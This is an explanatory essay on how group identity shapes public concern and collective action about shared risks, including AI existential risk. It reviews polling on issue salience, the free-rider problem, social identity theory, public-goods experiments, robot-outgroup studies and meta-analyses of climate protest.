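# Public concern about collective risks from AI: how group identity builds it and why it fades

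## What makes a shared risk hard to care about

A collective risk is a possible harm that falls on a whole group, so that no member can avoid it alone. Nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are the usual examples. Existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, is an extreme case because it threatens everyone. Social psychologists and political scientists have studied how people respond to such dangers for decades. Many people report worry, few of them act on it, and those who start often stop. Research on social identity, the part of a person's sense of self that comes from belonging to a group, offers one explanation of when people do respond. The idea is roughly that a shared danger starts to matter personally once people think of the threatened group as "us".

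### Concern, salience and mobilisation

People can care about a risk in several senses, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Concern means saying that one is worried about an outcome. Pollsters measure it by asking people how worried they are, and answering commits respondents to nothing. Salience is how highly people rank an issue among all the problems they have in mind. The usual measure is an open question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Counts of online searches are a rougher measure because they don't distinguish curiosity from fear. Mobilisation is the step from being concerned to acting with others, for example by signing petitions, donating, joining groups or protesting. Researchers can measure it by counting signatures, donations, members and protesters.

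Gallup's question is a poor way to measure concern about collective risks. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 906 American adults to one of four wordings of the question in September 2009 and recorded the first problem each person named.

| What respondents had to name | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
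| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody stops it | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey of 1,005 adults two months later found a similar contrast between the top and bottom wordings (2% against 21% for global warming or the environment). It also found that 76% wanted the federal government to put "a lot" or "a great deal" of effort into such future problems. So the same public looks indifferent or fairly alarmed depending on the question. The traditional wording leaves out global problems and future ones, and a catastrophe from AI would be both global and in the future.

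Changes in salience over time are also hard to interpret, because an issue can become less salient without people caring less about it. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) treats how much of a problem an issue is to a person as the product of how much it matters to them and how far conditions are from what they want. The "most important problem" is the issue with the largest product. Suppose a voter rates AI risk 8 for importance and 5 for how bad things are, which makes 40, and rates the economy 6 on both, which makes 36. If a recession raises the economy's second rating to 9, its product rises to 54, and the voter now names the economy even though their view of AI hasn't changed. Consistent with this, Wlezien found that mentions of the economy in Gallup's data for 1973 to 2000 rose when leading economic indicators got worse.

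Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that people give strikingly similar answers whether a survey asks about the most important "problem" or the most important "issue", and concluded that there was still no good measure of importance itself. Trackers with a fixed list also limit respondents to the options the pollster chose. YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US* uses such a list, and YouGov changed the procedure from two steps to one in June 2025, so comparisons across that date need care.

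The gap between agreeing and acting is larger still. Walgrave and Manssens, in *De Witte Mars als product van de media*, describe mobilisation as a race in which people drop out at every stage. Some people do not share the view behind the action. Some share it but are never asked to come. Others are asked, weigh the drawbacks against the likely benefits, and decide not to go. Still others intend to go but fall ill or run out of time. Walgrave and Manssens cite a study by the Dutch researchers Klandermans and Oegema (1987), in which only 5% of the people who agreed with the aims of a planned demonstration went to it. All the supporters who went had some formal or informal contact with the movement.

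The White March in Belgium was an exception to that last finding. On 20 October 1996, after the arrest of the child abductor Marc Dutroux, about 300,000 people joined the march, the largest demonstration in the country's history. No established organisation had called on them to take part. Walgrave and Manssens argue that newspapers mobilised them instead, and found that five Flemish papers gave about a third of their news pages to the case between mid-August and the end of October. Still, it took that much coverage, of crimes against particular children, to replace the usual network of contacts.

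### The 5-pence protest

Economics can explain some of that drop-out without psychology. Preventing a shared disaster is what economists call a public good, because if anyone gets the benefit, everyone does, including people who did nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which this causes trouble: what each member gets depends mainly on what the others contribute, members would probably lose more by contributing than they get back from it, and one member's choice has little effect on anybody else's. A self-interested person can then reason that if enough others act, the benefit will come anyway, and if they don't, one more contribution won't make the difference. People who reason this way don't contribute, and everyone ends up worse off than if all had contributed. Mancur Olson, an American economist, wrote the first book-length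 treatment, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and argued that the problem gets worse as groups get larger.

Suppose one person's attendance at a protest has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a disaster, and that the person values their own survival at £5 million. Both numbers are invented. To that person, in terms of self-interest, the protest is worth

£5,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = £0.05,

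or 5 pence. If the afternoon costs them £40 in time and train fares, their presence would have to be 800 times more effective, a 1 in 125,000 chance, before they broke even.

A greater danger gives a selfish person little more reason to protest. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 faces an expected loss of £500,000, which is plenty to worry about, but an afternoon of protest is still worth only 5 pence to them. If the effect of protesting grows in proportion to the danger, raising the chance of disaster from 1 in 10 to certainty raises that value to just 50 pence. This is why selfish people can have good reason to fear a disaster and almost none to protest against it, without being confused or insincere.

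Still, people do turn up to protests. Olson explained such participation by private side-benefits, such as the discounted insurance that some trade unions offer members. Protests also offer side-benefits, such as friends and a day out. People want others to think well of them too, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this motive weakens as groups grow, and that dislike of being the "sucker" who does the work for everyone else discourages people from taking part. People who join only for a side-benefit have no reason to stay if they find a better one elsewhere.

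The protest is worth far more if the protester also counts other people. In a country of 60 million, with everyone's survival valued at the same £5 million, it is worth £3 million. Even if the protester gives each fellow citizen only one thousandth of the weight they give themselves, it is worth about £3,000, which easily covers the cost of the afternoon. A very faint concern for the group would therefore be enough, provided that it extended to the whole group and the protester believed the 1 in 100 million figure. Psychology has to explain what sort of motive could do that.

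### Thinking as "we"

Henri Tajfel and John Turner, social psychologists at the University of Bristol, proposed social identity theory in the 1970s. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979), they place social behaviour on a line between two extremes. Near one end, people deal with each other purely as individuals, as old friends do, and near the other they act entirely as members of groups, as opposing soldiers do in battle. Tajfel and Turner had been struck by experiments in which researchers sorted people into groups on trivial grounds. The participants favoured their own group when handing out money, though they had nothing to gain and did not know who else was in it.

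Tajfel and Turner define a group as people who see themselves as belonging to the same category, have some emotional stake in it, and roughly agree on how to evaluate it. The members need not have met, so a nation can be a group in the full sense, and nothing in the definition rules out a species. But Tajfel and Turner also insist that a label applied by outsiders is not enough to create an identity, because the members must see the membership as part of who they are. Everyone is human, but it doesn't follow that many people think of themselves as humans in daily life. Psychologists use the phrase "identification with all humanity" for treating the whole species as one's ingroup, the group a person counts as "us". An outgroup is a group the person counts as "them".

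Turner and colleagues developed self-categorisation theory (1987). According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it grew out of the earlier theory and explains which identity becomes central to the self in a particular situation. On this view, the same woman can think of herself at different levels, as an individual, a nurse or a human being, depending on the circumstances. (Psychologists call the active identity "salient"; pollsters use the word differently, for issues.) When a group identity is active, she experiences what happens to the group as happening to her. That removes the gap between her payoff and the group's, on which the free-rider problem depends.

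But it does not make her protest any more likely to work. Group efficacy is the belief that the group can achieve its aim by acting together. A person can be quite sure that the crowd makes a difference even though their own presence adds almost nothing, and someone thinking as "we" may treat the belief about the crowd as the relevant one. Protest researchers also use the term politicised identity for identification with a group defined by its stand in a political struggle, such as climate activists. Such a group is much narrower than the set of people at risk.

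Tajfel and Turner also argue that people act as individuals as long as they believe they can leave a bad position on their own, through talent, hard work or luck, and act as group members when they believe they can't. They were writing about unequal social groups rather than disasters, but the idea also applies to collective risks. By definition, no one can escape a collective risk alone, but on their account people must recognise this before they act as a group. Someone who trusts in a remote farmhouse and a stock of tinned food still believes in an individual solution, whether or not it would work.

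The theory is also awkward to apply to humanity, which has no obvious outgroup. Tajfel and Turner hold that people value their group largely by comparing it with a relevant outgroup. How serious this problem is depends on how much of the original theory one keeps, and later researchers have dropped or softened parts of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that they have largely abandoned the hypothesis that favourable comparisons raise members' self-esteem, for lack of evidence, and that strong identification does not reliably produce bias in favour of the ingroup. Competitive settings increase the bias and cooperative ones reduce it. So a group identity seems possible without much of an outgroup, but one shared by eight billion people may not form as easily as one shared by eighty.

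### Empathy and principle

Social identity is one of several things that can make people take others into account, and the arithmetic of the £3 million protest is the same whichever motive is at work. In *Four Motives for Community Involvement*, Batson, Ahmad and Tsang (2002) sort motives by ultimate goal, meaning what a person wants for its own sake. Egoism aims at one's own welfare. Altruism aims at the welfare of particular other individuals, and its best-supported source is empathy, feeling for someone in need. Collectivism, which social identity should produce, aims at the welfare of a group. What they call principlism aims at upholding a moral principle such as justice.

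These motives can lead to the same behaviour until circumstances change. Batson and colleagues describe a student who volunteers at a nursing home to improve her résumé and achieves that goal on her first visit. They also describe a father who organises a children's baseball team because his daughter wants to play. He is motivated by real concern for another person, but he will probably lose his reason to run the team if she switches to tennis.

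Empathy for one member of a stigmatised group can improve attitudes to the whole group, but it needs somebody to feel for. Batson and colleagues doubt that anyone can empathise with an abstract category, and they expect the feeling to diminish with time, as emotions do. In research on charitable giving, the identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to give more to one named person than to a statistic about many. Compassion fade is a fall in feeling and help as the number of victims grows, though some researchers use the term for a fall over time. Empathy can even work against the common good. In experiments that Batson and colleagues cite, participants who felt empathy for one member of a group gave that member more of a scarce resource, at the expense of the rest. Human extinction is close to a worst case for this motive, since the potential victims are all of humanity and nobody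 has been harmed yet.

Moral principles easily cover strangers and large numbers of people, but Batson and colleagues find them weak in practice because people are good at persuading themselves that a principle does not apply to the case at hand. Collectivism is direct concern for a group's welfare. The group may be as small as a couple or as large as humanity, but the concern tends not to extend to people outside it. When people first thought of AIDS as a gay disease, many outside the gay community felt that it was somebody else's problem.

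Batson and colleagues think combinations of motives work best, with a principle broadening whom people care about and empathy or group feeling moving them to act. This is plausible, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. A crowd at a demonstration will usually contain all four motives, often within the same person, so turnout alone cannot show that identity was responsible. It helps to know whether people described themselves as members of a group before they acted, and whether they kept acting after the victim was no longer in the news.

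Four questions therefore apply to every episode of public concern about a collective risk. Who did people count as "us", everyone in danger or only those already campaigning? How worried were people, how salient was the risk to them, and how much did they do about it? How long did the worry, salience and action each last, since they can rise or fall separately? And what remained afterwards, such as an organisation, a law, a habit of giving, or a change in how some people saw themselves?

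## Group identity in laboratory dilemmas over shared resources

Researchers can isolate the effect of group feeling in a laboratory, which they cannot do by studying turnout at demonstrations. They put people into groups at random, let them make choices over real money and compare what they do. But the sums are small, and the groups usually last only as long as the session.

### Groups made from dots and paintings

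Muzafer Sherif's studies at American holiday camps, among the best-known early experiments on group conflict, set teams of boys against each other in contests that only one team could win. Tajfel and Turner argue that such open conflict is often enough to make people act as group members, but not necessary. Their evidence included the experiments with trivial groups that Tajfel, Billig and colleagues published in 1971 as *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour*.

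The participants were boys of 14 and 15 from a school in Bristol, 64 in one experiment and 48 in another. In the procedure that Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe in *Minimal Group Effect*, the boys guessed how many dots appeared on a screen or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The researchers then assigned each boy to a group at random and told him privately which one, saying it was based on his answers. Each boy then used tables of payments to divide money between other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He never gave money to himself.

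One table offered 13 pairs of payments in points, with each point worth a tenth of a penny. Three of the pairs show what was at stake.

| Boy in the chooser's own group | Boy in the other group | Total paid out | Own group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | +6 |

A boy who wanted to earn the most for his own group, or to get the most money out of the experimenters, would choose 19 points for his own group's member and 25 for the other group's. Only a boy who cared about being ahead would move past the equal split towards 7 and 1, which gives his own group's member 12 points less than the best option. Yet the lead over the other group was the clearest influence on the boys' choices, even when it cost their own group money. The total paid out had no significant effect. Many choices were compromises between a lead and an equal split, so the typical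 boy was only mildly partisan.

Later researchers have reproduced the basic result fairly reliably. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report a study of 20 countries by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), which found favouritism in all of them, to varying degrees. They also summarise a 2017 meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, in which favouritism tended to grow when researchers made the group identity more prominent or gave the members a common fate, and to shrink when they emphasised egalitarian values. The effect of common fate gives some reason to hope that a shared danger will create a group, since a collective risk by definition gives people a common fate. But labels alone don't always change behaviour. In the experiments in *Power and Status in Majority-Minority Relations*, members of minimal groups who had little or no power over the outcome did not discriminate, although they still showed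 prejudice.

These experiments measure favouritism, not willingness to give something up. The boys were handing out the experimenters' money, so favouring their own group cost them nothing personally. To test whether group identity can make people give up something of their own, researchers needed a situation in which each person's interests conflict with the group's.

### Restraint in a shared pool

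The American social psychologists Roderick Kramer and Marilynn Brewer created such a situation in three experiments with 172 undergraduates in 1984. Each participant sat at a computer and took points from a pool that six people appeared to share. The aim was to collect as many points as possible while making the pool last. Three of the other five players were fictitious, and the researchers controlled the feedback about what the group was doing.

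Kramer and Brewer varied which identity the participants had in mind. They told some that the study compared residents of their small community with people from other areas, which put all six players in the same group, and others that it compared young people with elderly people, which split the players in two. In another version the fictitious players were economics students, and in a third the researchers varied whether the players had a common fate. All three experiments supported the prediction that people hold back most when they see everyone sharing the pool as one group and can see that it is running out. Men and women responded differently in the first experiment, but that difference did not reappear.

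Group identity made a difference mainly once participants saw, from a number on a screen, that the resource was shrinking. Some collective risks have a similar measure, such as the water level in a reservoir, but a risk of sudden catastrophe may have none until it is too late.

Another reason these results may not apply to protests and donations is that protesting and donating are contributions, while the 1984 experiments only measured how far people refrained from taking. In a follow-up with 88 undergraduates, Brewer and Kramer (1986) asked some participants to take from a common pool and others to contribute to one. Participants treated the two tasks differently, even though the outcomes were equivalent.

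### How much concern a gift requires

A small contribution game shows what group identity would have to change. Four players each hold one token. A player can keep the token, which is worth 1, or give it, in which case every player, including the giver, receives 0.4. Each gift therefore turns 1 into 1.6, and if all four give, everyone ends up with 1.6 instead of 1. But a selfish player keeps the token, because giving it returns only 0.4 to them. This is the free-rider problem. Researchers call the 0.4 the marginal per capita return, which *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* explains as the individual's return from a contribution.

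Now suppose that a player puts a weight *w* on whatever each other player gains. A *w* of 0 means that they don't care about the others at all, and a *w* of 1 means that they care about each of the others as much as about themselves. Giving is then worth

0.4 + (3 × 0.4 × *w*) = 0.4 + 1.2*w*.

The player gives when this exceeds 1, which happens when *w* is greater than 0.5.

With 100 players and the same total return of 1.6, each player receives only 0.016 from a gift. The other 99 players together receive 1.584, so the player gives when

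0.016 + 1.584*w* > 1,

that is, when *w* is greater than about 0.62. The threshold has not risen much, but the giver's own return has nearly vanished. In the group of four, self-interest covers 40% of the cost of giving. In the group of 100 it covers 1.6%, and concern for others has to supply the rest. In large groups, then, nearly everything depends on *w*.

This version of the game splits a fixed benefit among more people. Protection from a disaster isn't split this way, because one person's safety doesn't use up anyone else's. If each of the 100 players still received 0.4 from every gift, *w* would need to exceed only about 0.015. For the same reason, a very slight concern for fellow citizens was enough to justify the afternoon of protest in the earlier example. In both cases, an additional player gives someone more reason to contribute only if they care about that player. Social identity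 theory predicts that they will care if they see the player as one of "us".

### Different goals or more trust

A selfish player does better by keeping the token whatever the other three players do, even when certain that they will all give. So trust alone cannot make a selfish person contribute in a game that they play only once.

Trust matters to people whose concern for others is conditional. Suppose a player puts a weight of 0.7 on anyone who gives and 0 on anyone who doesn't. If she expects all three of the others to give, giving is worth 0.4 + (3 × 0.4 × 0.7) = 1.24 to her, so she gives. If she expects only two of them to give, it is worth 0.96, so she keeps her token. Losing confidence in one other person is enough to change her mind, even though she cares about the group just as much as before.

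Group identity could therefore increase cooperation either by changing what people want, which would raise *w*, or by making them more confident that others will do their part. David De Cremer and Mark Van Vugt tried to separate these explanations in 1999. They first sorted participants into "proselfs", who usually try to get the most for themselves when dividing things with others, and "prosocials", who usually prefer equal shares or the largest joint gain. They then varied how strongly participants identified with their group and had them play a contribution game.

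Group identity could raise cooperation by building trust or by changing people's goals. Trust should matter most to prosocials, who already want to cooperate and hold back mainly when they fear that others will exploit them, whereas a change of goals should affect proselfs most, because their goals are not already collective. De Cremer and Van Vugt found that stronger identification raised proselfs' contributions and made little difference to those of prosocials. Greater trust in the others did not explain the increase. They concluded that identification had moved proselfs from a personal goal to a collective one, an idea known as the goal-transformation hypothesis.

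This is some of the better evidence that group identity can raise *w*, and the change appeared in the people who would otherwise have given least. But prosocials who already contribute a lot cannot contribute much more, so their lack of response could partly be a ceiling effect. The experiments also measured contributions shortly after the researchers had strengthened the identity, so they don't show whether the collective goal lasts even until the next day.

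### Favours in return

Toshio Yamagishi, a Japanese social psychologist, offered a less flattering explanation, arguing that people treat a group as a network for exchanging favours. In his account, they expect members to help one another and anyone who doesn't to lose the group's goodwill, so helping is a way to stay eligible for help. Psychologists call this bounded generalised reciprocity. It is "generalised" because the favour need not come back from the same person, and "bounded" because it applies only within the group.

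This explanation fits Tajfel's experiments, in which each boy divided money between others but also received whatever the others gave him. He could reasonably guess that members of his group would favour him, and that he ought to favour them in return. Yamagishi and his colleagues tested the idea in 1993 by paying participants a fixed sum, so that nobody's income depended on the choices of fellow members, and the favouritism largely disappeared.

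If Yamagishi is right, cooperation is unlikely in a group as large as humanity. Someone in Leeds who gives up a Saturday to reduce a global risk can't expect a stranger in Jakarta to notice, let alone return the favour. This problem is less serious for a campaign group that meets every week.

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) compared the two theories in a meta-analysis of experiments on cooperation within and between groups. They measured the difference in standard deviations, a unit in which researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Overall, people cooperated more with members of their own group by 0.32. Several of the details favour Yamagishi:

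- The difference was 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each person's result depends on what the others do, but only 0.19 in situations without such interdependence. An example is the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other simply receives what they are given.
- It was larger when both people knew each other's group than when only one of them did. Someone who doesn't know that I belong to their group has no special reason to favour me.
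- It was larger when people chose at the same time than when they took turns. Someone who moves second can respond to what the other person actually did and has less need to guess from group membership.

Favouritism in dictator games is still above zero, at 0.19, even though the recipient cannot return a favour, so some of it seems to come from caring more about the group. A defender of Yamagishi could answer that people bring habits into the laboratory from daily life, where favours usually are returned. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review of research with economic games, concludes that the mechanisms are not well understood and that it is unclear how much of the effect comes from concern for group members and how much from beliefs about how they will behave.

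Both explanations are probably partly correct. On these figures, the part of the effect that doesn't depend on expecting something in return is a bit less than half the size of the effect in social dilemmas, though the comparison is rough because the games also differ in other ways. That part is also small, which matters for large groups, where cooperation has to come mostly from concern for others.

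Balliet and his colleagues found that people cooperate more with their own group because they favour it, rather than because they want to harm the other group. Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017), in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, found the same pattern across a wide range of countries. They also found that concern for reputation increased cooperation with both ingroup and outgroup members. This could help a cause whose beneficiaries include outsiders, provided that other people can see who contributes.

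### Humanity as the group

Some people seem to count all of humanity as "us". In *All Humanity Is My Ingroup*, McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012) developed a questionnaire to measure this, the Identification With All Humanity Scale. It asks the same questions about people in the respondent's community, people in their country and people all over the world, such as how close the respondent feels to each group and how much they want to help its members in need. High scorers were more concerned about human rights and more willing to contribute to international relief. Members of human rights organisations scored well above a general sample of adults. Scores were also stable over time, which suggests a lasting trait rather than a mood.

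McFarland, Brown and Webb (2013), in *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct*, connect the scale with research on people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust. According to that research, the quality rescuers most often shared was a sense of belonging to one human family. They took enormous risks, so the motive can evidently be strong. But rescuers were rare, researchers interviewed them afterward, and the people they helped were usually physically present.

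The scale is also a less direct test of social identity theory than its name suggests. Reysen and Hackett, in *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity*, analysed answers from three samples and found that the scale measures two things. Some items are about helping, responsibility and loyalty, and others are the kind social identity researchers use to measure belonging. The items about helping accounted for much of the scale's link with other attitudes. It isn't very surprising that people who say they want to help everyone are more willing to donate to relief work. In terms of the token game, the scale is partly a self-report of *w*, so it can't show that a sense of belonging raises *w*.

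A game with real money gets round part of this problem. Buchan, Brewer and colleagues (2011), in *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation*, recruited members of the general population in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Each participant divided ten tokens among three accounts:

- A token in the personal account stayed with the participant.
- The researchers doubled every token in the local account and shared it among four people from the participant's area, so each of them received 0.5.
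- They tripled every token in the world account and shared it among 12 people, the same four and eight from other countries, so each received 0.25.

The world account produced the most money overall, but both the participant and their neighbours gained less from it than from the local account. Someone who cared only about people nearby would therefore choose it only if they hoped foreigners would be equally generous. Buchan and her colleagues could check for that hope because they asked participants what they expected others to contribute. People who identified more with the world as a whole gave more to the world account, beyond what their expectations of others could explain.

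This result partly answers Yamagishi's objection in the setting where it seemed most damaging. The researchers measured identification rather than assigning it, so some other trait, such as general kindness, might produce both the identification and the gifts. Participants also committed only a few tokens during one session.

Two later papers analyse the six-country experiments. *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2018) found that people were significantly less attached to the world than to their nation or local community, though those with more international connections tended to feel more attached to the world. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) reports that identifying with humanity did not weaken people's commitment to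 smaller groups. Participants who identified with the world pursued local and national goals at least as strongly as global ones.

Even people with compatible group identities must choose which group to contribute to. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 1,401 people played a repeated game with local and global options. Global cooperation fell when participants had a local option, but raising the returns from global cooperation restored it. How people saw the group affected their cooperation, and cooperating in turn changed how they saw the group. Organisers therefore don't need a strong shared identity to be in place before the first joint action.

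Brewer, who helped run the six-country research, also gave the best-known reason for doubting that humanity can be a group like any other. She argues that people benefit from belonging to a group because they can trust fellow members without checking each one's record, and that this trust requires a limit on who is entitled to it. People also want to belong while remaining distinct from others, which a category that includes everybody doesn't allow. Grimalda cites Brewer's work and raises a similar worry about global cooperation.

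The six-country results are compatible with this argument. People can identify with the world, but on average they do so less than with groups that have a border. Brewer's argument requires a boundary but not an enemy. Humanity has a boundary in principle, since many things are not human. People seldom think of those things as a rival category, though they might think of intelligent machines that way.

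### Robots as "them"

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, tested this idea in six studies with more than 3,000 participants in total. They reasoned that differences of race or religion seem smaller when compared with the difference between a person and a robot. They call a sense of closeness with all other people "panhumanism", which is similar to identification with all humanity.

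| Participants | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 181 | Asked people how anxious robots and various human groups made them | Those more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced (correlations of −0.16 to −0.25) |
| 323 | Gave people an article presenting robot workers as either a growing force or a fad | The first article slightly reduced two of three measures of prejudice (by 0.22 standard deviations each) |
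| 599 | Asked people to rate outgroup members as in-laws, doctors or leaders, with or without a humanoid robot on the list | Outgroup members scored about 8 points higher out of 100 when the list included the robot |
| 729 | Asked people to share out bonuses in an imaginary community, with or without robot workers | Black workers got $1.29 less than White workers with robots present, and $4.67 less without them |
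| 583 | Asked people to write about robot workers, an anxious moment or breakfast | Those who wrote about robots put about one more human group in the same box as themselves, but were no less prejudiced overall |
| 607 | Gave people a passage about robots marrying people, taking jobs and running for office | People felt closer to humanity, by 0.65 of a step on a six-step scale, and rated outgroups about 5 points higher out of 100 |

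Combining the six studies, Jackson and colleagues estimate that making people think about robots reduces prejudice by 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect. In the last two studies, they also used a statistical model to test whether panhumanism explained the reduction, and the results were consistent with that explanation. However, the essay study found no overall reduction for panhumanism to explain. They suggest this may be due to chance or to their unusual measure, which had people drag groups into boxes.

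Several of the other results have simpler explanations. People who have just considered a humanoid robot as a husband for their daughter may find an immigrant more appealing by comparison, without feeling any closer to humanity. In the final study, the passage about robots ended by asking participants how they might feel about other humans, which comes close to telling them what the researchers hoped to find. In the first study, Jackson and colleagues subtracted each person's average from their answers. This removes differences in how people use rating scales, but it can also create negative correlations by itself, because a person who scores above their own average on one item must score below it on others.

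Some evidence from outside the laboratory also points the other way, including data that Jackson and colleagues collected. Across 37 nations, those that had automated fastest over 42 years also had larger increases in open prejudice, and rising unemployment explained part of the link. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* likewise describes how automation can increase competition for jobs and so strain relations between native-born workers and immigrants. Jackson and colleagues propose that the effect depends on how people think of the machines. People might see a humanoid robot as a member of another group, but they see a self-service till as a labour-saving device and may blame foreigners if they lose work to it.

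Machines that seem too human may cause a different problem, because contact with them seems to blur the boundary that would have to define humanity as a group. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports research in which people who saw machines display emotional intelligence came to regard the machines as more humanlike, and could then regard other people as less human. They also became more likely to mistreat people. People who chat daily with a sympathetic assistant may not see AI as an outside group at all.

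The idea that AI could unite humanity has limited experimental support. None of these studies measured whether people would give up time or money to protect humanity, and none followed the participants to see if the feeling lasted. Most of the robots were fellow workers rather than a threat to anyone's life.

### What people think is bad about extinction

Someone who cares about all of humanity may still care mainly about the people alive now, rather than about humanity's survival. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied this in *The psychology of existential risk* with 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students. They adapted the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranks these from best to worst in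 that order. The question is whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead is worse than the step from 80% dead to extinction.

Parfit thought the second step, to extinction, was far worse because it also destroys every future generation. Most participants disagreed, and in the basic version only about a quarter judged that step the greater loss. Participants thought extinction needs to be prevented but did not regard it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

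The majority's answer makes sense if they were counting deaths. The first step kills 80% of the population and the second kills the remaining 20%, so the first causes four times as many deaths. Schubert and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the scenario so that immediate human deaths no longer dominated the comparison. When the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to a little under half. Asking people to think about the long-term consequences had a similar effect. The share rose most, to roughly three quarters, when participants were told that survivors would go on to build a utopia.

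For the token game, this means that when most people think of everyone at risk, they seem to apply *w* to those now living and not to future generations. They may still care about extinction, since eight billion deaths are a very large loss even if future generations aren't counted. But leaving those generations out suggests that few people ordinarily think of humanity as patriots think of a nation, as something whose survival matters apart from that of its present members. The response to the utopia suggests that people's expectations also matter, because someone who expects little good from the future has less reason to mind losing it.

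## Climate protest and the role of activist identity

Climate activists give up far more than the few tokens at stake in a laboratory game, and some have gone to prison. Many more people worry about the climate but stay at home. Psychologists who study protest want to know what distinguishes the two groups, and many think part of the answer is whether a person identifies with the movement.

### The social identity model

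By the 2000s psychologists had three main explanations of protest. People might protest because they feel their group has suffered an injustice, because they believe the group can bring about change by acting together, or because they identify with the group. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined the three in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*. In their model, identifying with a group leads people to protest directly, and indirectly by making them angrier about injustice and more confident that the group can bring about change.

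A woman who thinks of herself as part of the climate movement might hear that ministers have approved a new coal mine. She feels that the decision wrongs "us" and gets angry. She also believes that the movement can stop the mine. Her anger and this belief both give her a reason to join the protest, but she may go even if she is only mildly angry and rather doubtful about the outcome, because going is what people in the movement do.

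Van Zomeren and colleagues tested the model by pooling 182 samples from earlier research. In this table, a correlation of 0 means a motive had no link with protest, and 1 means it predicted protest perfectly.

| Motive | Samples | People | Average correlation with protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 64 | 10,051 | .38 |
| Injustice | 65 | 15,855 | .35 |
| Efficacy | 53 | 12,758 | .34 |

Psychologists call correlations of this size medium. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .38 means that about 62% of the people in the top half for identity are also in the top half for protest, compared with 38% of everyone else. That is a real difference, but many people who identify strongly are still in the bottom half for protest.

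In 27 of the samples researchers had measured all three motives, so van Zomeren and colleagues could estimate how much of identity's link with protest runs through the other two. A rise of one standard deviation in identity went with a rise of 0.26 in the sense of injustice and 0.19 in efficacy. A rise of one in either of those went with 0.28 more protest, and identity had a direct link of 0.21. The total is

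0.21 + (0.26 × 0.28) + (0.19 × 0.28) = 0.21 + 0.073 + 0.053 = 0.336,

so a bit more than a third of the link runs through injustice and efficacy. This calculation takes the order of events for granted, though. Other psychologists have proposed the reverse order, in which people get angry about the same thing, come to believe that they can change it together, and start to see themselves as a group as a result.

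Politicised identity, such as seeing oneself as an activist, had an average correlation of .43 with protest, compared with .34 for identifying with the disadvantaged group itself. This is some of the main evidence that activist identity is especially powerful, but part of the correlation may be close to a tautology. People who call themselves climate activists are partly describing what they do, so we would expect the label to predict willingness to go on a march.

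Researchers in these studies usually asked people whether they approved of protest or intended to take part, rather than measuring whether they did. The correlation with identity was .49 for attitudes, .37 for intentions and .30 for behaviour. Some of the behaviour data came from people's own reports of past protest, which happened before the researchers measured identity and may have helped to create it.

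### Moral conviction and the problem of cause

Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) covered a much larger literature in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage*, a meta-analysis of 1,235 effects from 403 samples and 123,707 people. They added morality as a fourth motive alongside identity, injustice and efficacy, and found that its strongest form was moral conviction, roughly the belief that an issue is a matter of right and wrong. Each of the four motives had a medium-sized link with action and predicted it when the others were taken into account. In their revised model, morality and identity encourage action both directly and through injustice and efficacy.

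Agostini and van Zomeren's online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, gives separate figures for behaviour and for weaker measures such as intentions.

| Motive | Correlation with intentions and attitudes | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | .43 | .30 |
| Injustice | .39 | .25 |
| Efficacy | .40 | .24 |
| Morality | .36 | .36 |

Morality is the only motive that doesn't weaken when people have to act. This is a little surprising, since Batson and colleagues expected principles to be weak in practice. But the figure for moral behaviour is based on only ten effects, so it could easily change.

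A bigger weakness is that nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Of the 820 effects classified in the supplement by whether they allow a causal reading, only 30 (less than 4%) do. For identity, only 6 of 264 do. Those six average .39, almost the same as in the correlational studies, but with so few of them the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from .21 to .54. Van Zomeren and colleagues argued in 2008 that the motives do cause protest, partly because the studies that allowed causal conclusions gave similar results to the others. But they counted studies that measured a motive first and protest later as causal evidence. That is better than measuring both at once, but someone who is already getting involved in a movement may start to call herself an activist months before her first march.

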